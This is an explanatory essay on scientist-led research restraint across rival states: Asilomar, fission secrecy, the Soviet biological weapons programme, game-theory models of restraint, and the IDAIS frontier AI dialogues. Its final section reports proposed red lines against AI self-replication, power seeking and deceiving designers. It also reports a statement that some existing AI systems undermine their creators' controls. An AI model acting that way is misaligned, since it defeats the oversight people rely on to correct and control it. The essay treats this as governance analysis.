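# Research restraint led by scientists across rival states, and its lessons for frontier AI

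## What scientist-led restraint is and where it came from

A scientist-led norm is a rule of restraint that researchers agree among themselves, initially without a treaty or law behind it. The best-known example began in 1974, when a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments. They then called a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to settle the terms for resuming the work. Scientists have since tried something similar with dangerous influenza viruses, human embryo editing and synthetic life. Some now want to do it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading developers of these models work in two rival states, the United States and China.

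A scientist-led norm differs from treaties, laws and company policies in who makes it and what happens to someone who ignores it. States make treaties and hold one another to them. Legislatures make laws that bind everyone in their territory, and courts enforce them. A company policy binds one company, and its management can change it. A scientist-led norm is meant to cover a whole field, including people who never agreed to it, and at first the only penalty for ignoring it is colleagues' disapproval.

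Scientist-led restraint can take several forms. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a kind of research, for a set time or until conditions are met. A red line is a stated limit that no researcher, developer or AI system should cross, and it normally has no end date. A publication limit lets the work continue but holds back the results. In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, recounts that some refused, and that Szilard's fallback, having journals register papers but delay printing them, also depended on goodwill.

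A funder's refusal, by contrast, reaches people who never agreed to hold back. In the summer of 1974, the French government's research agency imposed a halt on the disputed genetic experiments simply through its review of grants, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). This is the fullest account of these events by someone close to them; Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975 to 1981. A grant is a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input through which someone can stop forbidden work, or at least notice it.

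### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with bacterial genes. He also planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard of the plan and phoned Berg to object. Berg asked around, found that others were uneasy too, and postponed the *E. coli* work.

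One laboratory's caution was no longer enough once the technique became easy. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference on nucleic acids about an enzyme that let researchers splice DNA from almost any source. The participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to Berg. Meanwhile, other laboratories were requesting plasmids, the small rings of bacterial DNA used to carry foreign genes. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

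Berg and six colleagues met for a day at MIT in April 1974 and drafted an open letter. Four more scientists signed later, including Stanley Cohen, a plasmid specialist who had threatened to write his own letter because he feared for his field. The letter, published in July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would introduce antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacteria that did not already have it. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other viruses. The letter also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated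 risk".

The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 and was, by Fredrickson's account, disorderly. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the halt lifted without the kind of restrictions being proposed. A British bacteriologist asked the panel that had drafted the strictest rules how many of its members had ever handled epidemic pathogens, and they admitted they had very little experience. On the third evening a group of lawyers explained legal liability, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this did much to focus the participants' attention. The organisers stayed up that night writing a provisional statement, and Berg called for a show of hands shortly after the lunch bell the next day. Four or five people voted against, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording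 he had not seen.

Most participants accepted a principle for restarting the work. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment meant both physical barriers and biological ones, in the form of hosts and carriers too fragile to survive outside the laboratory.

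| Level | Example of an experiment | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not ordinarily swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying random fragments of mammalian DNA in bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened hosts and carriers |
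| High | Extending the drug resistance of the more virulent human pathogens | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and carriers |
| Not to be done yet | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | None adequate at the time |

The scale shifted the argument from whether to allow the research to where on it each experiment belonged. Nearly everyone could resume some research, which probably explains much of the majority's support.

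The day after the conference, the new NIH committee turned the voluntary statement into interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 full guidelines replaced them, which the National Institutes of Health (1976) described as stricter than what Asilomar had proposed. The guidelines bound the agency's own laboratories and its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that they were not law, but an agency could enforce them on anyone who took federal money, and most companies chose to follow them as well. Bills to regulate the research directly never reached the floor in the Congress of 1977–78. The rules then loosened as fears faded, and in 1981 the committee voted to exempt work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. A year later it declined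 to add a ban on making biological weapons, reasoning that the 1972 treaty against such weapons already covered the matter.

### Who attended, and what stayed off the agenda

Attendance at the Asilomar conference was by invitation. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. A few scientists came from companies, including Merck and General Electric. Five scientists came from Moscow and one from Warsaw, but nobody came from China.

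At the close, Alexander Bayev, a nucleic acid chemist, said on behalf of the Soviet delegation that he and his colleagues agreed with the consensus. The delegation's message was that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Fredrickson thought the remarks also sounded wistful, since Stalin's rule had badly damaged Soviet genetics and the field still lagged.

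The organisers deliberately kept the agenda narrow. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an AI safety institute, notes that they explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, defend leaving out ethics and law on the grounds that time was short and the applications were still speculative. Participants also largely left money undiscussed. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reporting from a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at the same site, writes that Berg had learned a few weeks before the conference that two universities had secretly moved to patent a key technique. Had that come out, the conference would have looked like an attempt to get rich. The exclusion of military uses matters more here because it removed the one subject that American and Soviet delegations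 could not have discussed freely. Their easy agreement is therefore little evidence of whether they could have agreed on anything their governments cared about.

### Two readings of Asilomar

The organisers regard the episode as a success of self-restraint. Two of them, Berg and Singer, write that the moratorium was "universally observed", that the country avoided restrictive legislation, and that flexible guidelines let regulators relax the rules as knowledge grew. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *America and the International Future of Science* goes further and credits the conference with promoting international peace and security. It gives too little support for that claim, and it wrongly places the NIH guidelines before the conference instead of after it.

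The other reading is that a small group of experts settled a public question among themselves and excluded everyone else. On the third day of the meeting, participants received an open letter from the group Science for the People. Its signatories, who included molecular biologists, said that their profession could not wisely regulate the work alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the model protected scientists' autonomy in the short run and led to distrust later. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, bring together a large body of similar criticism, which holds that experts define the risk and the public and its regulators can only react.

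The two camps mostly accept the same facts, and their main disagreement is over whether a more open process could have reached agreement at all. Sheldon Krimsky, the historian who compiled the best-known list of the meeting's faults, conceded that opening it up risked losing control of the issues. But in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, Aidinoff and Kaiser report that a review board of citizens met twice a week through the autumn of 1976 and debated the research in public. The board produced rules tougher than the federal ones, and the city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. A more open process did reach agreement there, though it took months and covered one city.

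I would be easy to overrate the success as well.

The halt lasted about seven months and covered two types of experiment. The feared hazards never appeared. Nobody gave up much or had a strong reason to cheat.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, held an invitation-only meeting at the same conference centre and issued 23 voluntary Asilomar AI Principles. Blue and Hogan think the meeting repeated the old faults and gave industry a more central role. The resemblance is weaker than the shared name suggests. The 1974 letter named particular experiments and stopped them, and the conference then had to decide how to restart them, whereas the AI principles did not stop any research. The institute did not call for a halt until March 2023, when it proposed a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

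### Compliance, verification and rival states

Compliance means keeping to a norm, whether or not anyone can check. Verification means establishing that another party is complying without relying on its word. The 1974 moratorium seems to have had compliance with almost no verification. The field consisted of a few dozen laboratories whose staff met constantly, and no breach came to light. That is decent evidence that everyone observed the moratorium, but it is not proof, and a related case gives some reason for caution. Fredrickson notes that when the NIH began sharing certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an undertaking about precautions, a number of them did not honour it.

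The organisers' draft statement had a section on monitoring, but the conference never discussed it, and the organisers dropped it from the final version, partly because it suited mainly American institutions. They put a model for monitoring compliance in an appendix to their report instead. The NIH later planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, but readers would still have to take the authors' word for it. The closest thing to verification came from the Cambridge citizens' board, which called for regular inspections of laboratories.

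None of these mechanisms operated between rival states. Fredrickson observes that scientists share discoveries worldwide, while funding decisions and ethical judgments stay national. NIH grants reached some European laboratories, which gave the agency a little leverage in Paris but presumably none in Moscow. The threat of lawsuits that swayed the Americans at Asilomar came from American courts. Reporters and city politicians could expose a careless laboratory in Massachusetts, but a Soviet institute faced nothing comparable. Contact was also limited. In 1978, for example, Fredrickson delivered proposed revisions of the guidelines to Bayev's institute in person.

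Military interest makes restraint harder to maintain, because a government that wants the forbidden work can fund it and hide it. Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in their country's secret biological weapons programme. Restraint can also reveal information. When papers on fission grew scarce in the leading American physics journal, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues took the silence as confirmation that the subject had military value, and pressed their government harder to act.

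For frontier AI, the question is whether researchers in rival states can agree on a limit that holds without relying on trust alone. Anyone building such an agreement first has to judge whether restraint can hold at all, given what each side stands to gain by breaking it. They then have to bring the right people together, agree on the limit, and maintain it through whoever controls funding and publication. Someone will eventually cross it, so the others need a way to find out and a planned response. The next steps are to check compliance, develop verification that a rival would accept, and involve governments, because scientists can't enforce the limit themselves.

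## Judging whether restraint among researchers can hold

Before inviting anyone to a meeting, an organiser can test whether restraint is likely to hold. Suppose two laboratories can each do a dangerous experiment, and each has to decide whether to hold back without knowing what the other will do. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of each outcome to one laboratory. The other laboratory faces the same values.

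| | The other holds back | The other goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Go ahead | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for scientists in rival states is that both sides hold back, since neither falls behind or runs the risk. A side that goes ahead alone gets the credit but creates the danger. The worst outcome for either side is to hold back while its rival goes ahead, because the rival gets the credit and both still face the danger.

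Let *p* be the chance that the other laboratory holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and going ahead is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore the better choice when 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, which happens when *p* is more than 2/3. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Meetings and public promises can help by raising *p*.

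If the payoff for going ahead alone rises from 3 to 6, going ahead is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*. That is always 2 more than holding back, however much the laboratories trust each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which talking will not solve but a penalty can, if the chance of being caught times the resulting loss exceeds 2. A laboratory with a one in four chance of being caught would have to stand to lose more than 8, twice what joint restraint is worth to it. Colleagues' disapproval is unlikely to be that great a loss when the prize is large.

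### More than two laboratories

Most fields have more than two laboratories, and small doubts about each one add up. Suppose 20 groups could do the forbidden work and each is 98% likely to comply in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance of a year without a breach is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Over five years, the chance falls to 13%, compared with 60% if there were only five groups. For 20 groups to have a 90% chance of getting through five years without a breach, each would have to be about 99.9% reliable every year.

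This also affects whether a laboratory that would rather comply does so. If a breach by any other laboratory is as bad for it as the rival's breach in the first example, it needs a better than 2/3 chance that all 19 others will hold back. If each is 98% likely to hold back, that chance is 68%, barely enough. If each is 97% likely, it is 56%, and the laboratory does better to go ahead. A rumour that a few groups might not comply could therefore undo an agreement that nearly everyone wanted to keep.

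The model treats laboratories' choices as independent, but real laboratories share funders and read the same news, so one breach may set off several more. It also leaves out their repeated dealings with each other, which make restraint easier because a laboratory that cheats can lose future cooperation. It assumes that all laboratories are equally capable and agree on the danger. Most seriously, it gives each laboratory a single set of payoffs, when a scientist, an employer and a government may want different things from the same experiment.

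### Six conditions

The arithmetic points to six things for an organiser to look into.

| Condition | Its place in the model | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain from going alone | The 3 or the 6 | What would the first group win, and who would get it? |
| Few able groups | The 20 | How many could do the work now, and how many in five years? |
| A chokepoint | Keeps down the number able to go ahead | Which grant, material or journal does the work depend on, and who controls it? |
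| A visible breach | The chance of being caught | Would outsiders notice within months, within years or never? |
| Someone able to punish | The loss if caught | Who could impose a real cost, and would they? |
| A clear line | Affects both trust and detection | Would two experts who dislike each other agree that an act crosses it? |

An agreement doesn't need all six in equal measure. Trust may be enough when the gain from going alone is small, but when the gain is large, the agreement needs both visibility and punishment. The model multiplies these two, so there is no deterrent if either is zero. The recombinant DNA moratorium was an easy case because the field was small and nobody had much reason to cheat. Two histories involving hostile states are harder cases.

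### Withholding fission results, 1939–42

Leo Szilard began arguing for secrecy in nuclear physics in 1935, before anyone had discovered fission. He proposed sharing results in the dangerous area only among physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, which draws on Szilard's papers, he expected many people to find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

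Leo Szilard learned of uranium fission in New York in January 1939. He urgently needed to know whether a splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others in a chain reaction. He and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, were looking at the same physics but weighed the consequences differently. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions.

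On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, saying that a cable might follow if physicists agreed to withhold results. No cable had arrived when the French published their finding in March that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, finally cabled Paris with Szilard's plan to delay printing and send manuscripts privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and so did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

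Joliot turned down the plan to withhold publication within days. The official American account, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a single published letter. Weart, who also drew on interviews, found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, expected someone else to publish first, and needed the credit to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that private manuscripts could be kept out of Germany. As far as he knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group.

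In the model's terms, Joliot's gain from publishing was high and his estimate of *p* was low, partly because the French wrongly assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the problem. Only Columbia was running a similar experiment, so the situation was close to the two-laboratory case. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or another leading physicist would have made the plan more plausible. Fermi had written to Joliot in February but had not mentioned secrecy. In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

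A second American attempt, in 1940, was much more successful. That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his position on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors. They agreed to send him papers on fission, and a group of physicists decided which ones to hold back. Breit promised that the papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit, which reduced the gain from breaking ranks. Because the journals cooperated, within weeks the physicists controlled what America published on fission, without any government involvement. The war also helped by persuading people who had earlier opposed secrecy.

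Deciding which papers to withhold was harder. On 15 June, as Breit was setting up his system, the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium. The Berkeley researchers had not connected their work with fission. Fermi, by contrast, had reluctantly withheld a measurement that spring, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore suit a reactor. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong and abandoned carbon for a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's measurement could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

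The American silence was an achievement of scientific self-discipline, but it was not restraint between rivals, because the physicists continued the research and hid it. Like Kurchatov's group, another Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, read something into the silence. In 1942 he searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published on fission for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he wrote to Stalin, arguing that both sides must be building a bomb. His letter was not the only cause of the small Soviet programme that began around the end of that year. The Wilson Center's introduction to a letter from Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, also credits intelligence reports. Flerov's inference shows a problem with any publication limit between rivals, because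 journals look equally empty whether laboratories have stopped work or continued it in secret.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The second history concerns a treaty, which is formally stronger than any agreement among scientists. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Soviet Union signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme.

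The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually covered 40 to 50 facilities. Some of its plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, who worked in the programme, includes the Soviet Academy of Sciences among the institutions that took part.

The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov did much to bring this about. He advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, and knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) argues that Ovchinnikov won state support for genetic engineering by promoting its military uses. In a possibly apocryphal remark, Ovchinnikov said that offering the Communist Party ten drugs would get you nowhere, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several former weapons scientists said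 that he was not interested in the weapons themselves.

Assigning each side a single set of payoffs is most misleading for the Soviet germ weapons programme. Some Soviet defence officials saw little need for germ weapons in a country with a growing nuclear arsenal, so the gain to the state was open to doubt, but biologists clearly stood to gain money and influence. An eminent scientist helped tempt the government into the work, whereas plans for scientist-led restraint tend to assume that governments will tempt scientists.

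Trust was also low, even after the Americans gave up their weapons. Soviet officials doubted that the Americans had really stopped, and the KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that they had not. Until mid-1971, American agencies made this worse by feeding Moscow false reports of a hidden US programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision, and Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known the truth. Distrust may therefore have been more a justification for the decision than a cause of it.

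Contact between scientists did not expose the breach. Nobody at Asilomar seems to have noticed that some of the Soviet delegates had links to the programme. A more striking example is a meeting in Moscow in October 1986, when delegations from the American and Soviet academies spent two days discussing biological weapons at Ovchinnikov's own institute. Zilinskas quotes a later director of that institute as saying it was one of five Academy institutes chosen to carry out the state's secret decrees.

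Scientists can be honest with foreign colleagues and still not know what their own government is doing. *Meeting of the Delegations of the U.S. National Academy of Sciences*, the American record of talks with Soviet scientists, describes a very good atmosphere. A Soviet physician gave a two-hour lecture, with autopsy slides, on the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet authorities had blamed on contaminated meat. One Soviet delegate said he did not think anyone was violating the convention. Some may have been sincere, since Soviet delegates mentioned privately that officials had briefed them on the outbreak for the first time before this meeting. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* recounts that the outside world learned only in 1992 that the anthrax had leaked from a weapons laboratory.

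The treaty also didn't clearly define what research it banned. Joshua Lederberg, the geneticist who led the American delegation, told the meeting that defining forbidden research might be a more serious problem than verifying compliance, since vaccine work needs almost the same tools and training. He had earlier noticed a possible loophole, which he described in a memo titled *Soviet Interpretations of Recombinant DNA*. Someone could argue that synthetic DNA was neither a biological agent nor a toxin. These ambiguities probably did more to hide the breach than to cause it, since the treaty prohibited stockpiled weapons under any interpretation.

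The director of one of the programme's main research facilities exposed it by defecting to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the treaty came into force. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992 and promised to dismiss the officials responsible, but they kept their jobs. Later talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed. Only two superpowers had to comply, and by then one had good evidence against the other, but this was not enough to enforce the treaty because nobody was able or willing to make Moscow lose more from the breach than it gained.

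### Which game frontier AI resembles

Researchers disagree about the payoffs in frontier AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this definition, any state that slows down for safety loses security, so both cut safety work to the minimum. The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition leaves out catastrophes that harm both states.

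*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) focuses on that shared danger. It argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could bring war, loss of control over the AI or a seizure of power at home, and that these risks make the race a trust dilemma. In its illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and being left behind 0. By the calculation used above for two laboratories, restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/9. If these payoffs are right, even very imperfect checks on a rival could support an agreement.

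The argument depends almost entirely on that figure of 10, however, and governments would have to believe it. The paper describes a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the state doesn't. If that state fears Chinese dominance as much as loss of control, it will build its own.

A third model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), lets the payoffs vary. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely, how much the winner gains over the loser, how far apart the rivals are, and how uncertain the technology is. If catastrophe looks bad enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it looks less bad, they face a trust dilemma,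 and if it looks less bad still, they race. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it, which cannot happen in a model with two identical laboratories.

In this model, the outcome depends on the danger that governments perceive. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that the perceived danger is rising, though public worry is weak evidence of how a government will weigh a military advantage. Scientists cannot do much about the value of winning, but they have some influence on perceived danger because they can produce and explain evidence about the risk. Szilard failed partly because neither Fermi nor Joliot believed that a bomb was near.

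An agreement can also start out sound and weaken over time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Cooperation is possible as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than each country gains from the pause. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, which gives the leader time to respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated later could advance faster. After two years, catching up would take less than six months. In the main example, voluntary cooperation is possible only for the first 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

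These figures come from an invented scenario, so nobody should plan around month 18.9. The direction of the effect matters more than the exact numbers. If the follower begins with as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly level. An organiser should therefore repeat the test at fixed intervals and whenever the gap narrows.

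Frontier AI meets some of the six conditions better than others. Few groups can do the work, and they depend on scarce chips and enormous data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* expects rivals to be able to see those data centres being built, but warns that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. A country that went ahead alone could gain enormously, and it is hard to name anyone who could punish the United States or China for doing so. AI scientists can't, but they have more say over where to draw the line and whether their counterparts in the other country believe the danger is real. Both require scientists from the two countries to meet.

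## Bringing AI scientists from rival states together

In October 2023 four senior computer scientists invited colleagues from China, North America and Europe to Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The four were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The meeting became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and four more had followed by April 2026.

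IDAIS is a Track II dialogue, in which experts or former officials from different countries talk without speaking for their governments. Its founders avoided a weakness of Szilard's 1939 secrecy plan, which seemed in Paris to lack eminent backers. Two of China's most eminent computer scientists back the invitations IDAIS sends to Chinese scientists.

### Organisers, money and hosts

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that now runs the series. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the forum started inside FAR.AI, an American AI safety organisation, and became independent in the second half of 2024. At least some of its funding is also American. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000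 in 2026. These American ties make the Chinese hosts important, because without them IDAIS could look like an American project with Chinese guests.

The forum works with different partners at each meeting. The table draws mainly on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Dates | Partners | What the statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
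| Ditchley Park | 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | A call for red lines and compulsory registration of powerful models |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Five specific red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency plans and research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | A call for red lines that others can verify |
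| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of attacks by non-state actors |

Yao heads the Qi Zhi Institute. BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are government-backed institutes that build AI models themselves. None of the five meetings took place in the United States.

### Drafting, signing and meeting officials

Participants usually settle the text before they meet officials. In Beijing they finished the statement on the first day and spent the second with senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, among the company heads. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the scientists in Venice spent the first half of the meeting on the statement and then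 presented it to policy experts. This order gives officials less chance to bargain over the wording. The separation isn't strict, though, because Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the Venice meeting on its second day and signed the statement.

The organisers presumably arrive with a draft, since five red lines and a plan for enforcing them are a lot to write in a day. They also prepare between meetings. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Tsinghua to discuss AI safety with Yao and others, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

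Participants can decline to sign a meeting's statement, and people can sign without attending in person. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, reports that more than 20 people attended the Ditchley meeting and only some signed; the published list has 19 names. Three prominent Chinese signers of the Venice statement, including former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, took part remotely, according to Tsinghua AIR's *AI Safety Is a "Global Public Good"* (2024).

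The organisers also seem to choose their dates with governments in mind. The Ditchley participants published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the first intergovernmental AI Safety Summit. The Shanghai meeting ended the day before China's main AI conference opened in the same city.

### The Beijing red lines

The first statement, printed in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), called for red lines but did not specify any. It also called for governments to be able to shut down a system that crossed one, along with every copy. Five months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines and described the list as open to additions.

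| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to make copies or better versions of itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability also counts. | Ability |
| Power seeking | Take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | Behaviour |
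| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | Effect on users |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Ability |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing any of the other lines | Ability |

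The cyberattack line limits ability, so a developer would breach it by building a sufficiently capable model, even if nobody used it to attack anything. Testers can therefore find a breach before any harm occurs, but the line also puts many useful systems under suspicion, because the skills needed to attack software overlap with those needed to protect it. A limit on behaviour avoids this problem, but a breach may become visible only after the system has acted.

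The other four lines depend on the deception line, because if a model can hide its abilities from testers, they can put little trust in a clean result on self-copying or weapon design.

Much of the wording would be hard to apply. The statement does not specify how much power is undue, how much help with a weapon is substantial or how large a financial loss is serious. The line on weapons can also be read as forbidding the AI system itself, rather than its user, from violating the conventions, although only states are parties to them. Read literally, the replication line requires human assistance as well as approval, so a developer who approved an AI system's plan to improve itself and then let it do all the work would still cross it.

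The statement also proposed how to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and developers and government funders would each spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

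These are all requests to governments and companies. Unlike the biologists of 1974, the signers did not promise to stop any of their own work. The Beijing red lines are therefore closer to a proposed norm than to one already in force.

### Verification and the turn to non-state actors

The Venice meeting addressed enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be near a red line. Developers whose models passed such a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The statement also called for states to cooperate on AI safety separately from their competition over capabilities.

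Its call for verification research went furthest towards an agreement between rivals. It proposed methods for checking safety claims made by developers and, eventually, by other states. Funds financed by many governments and philanthropists would support the work so that no single country controlled it. Scientists from different countries would develop the methods together and try to defeat them. The possible tools included independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The Beijing statement had already called for ways to test whether a system crosses a red line. Scientists could start work on these tests and the verification methods before governments accepted any limit.

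In Shanghai the participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, much of the Shanghai statement echoed earlier ones, but those had placed the risks largely in the future. The Shanghai participants asserted that some existing AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' controls. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, so it is not a neutral observer.

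The London statement shifted the focus from AI systems escaping control to people misusing them. It predicted that non-state actors with very limited means would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. It proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delayed release, and write them into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises. Developers would also check the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities and give trusted defenders early access. For biology, the statement recommended removing hazardous material from training data and requiring that orders for synthetic DNA be screened. Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026) prints the full text in English and Chinese.

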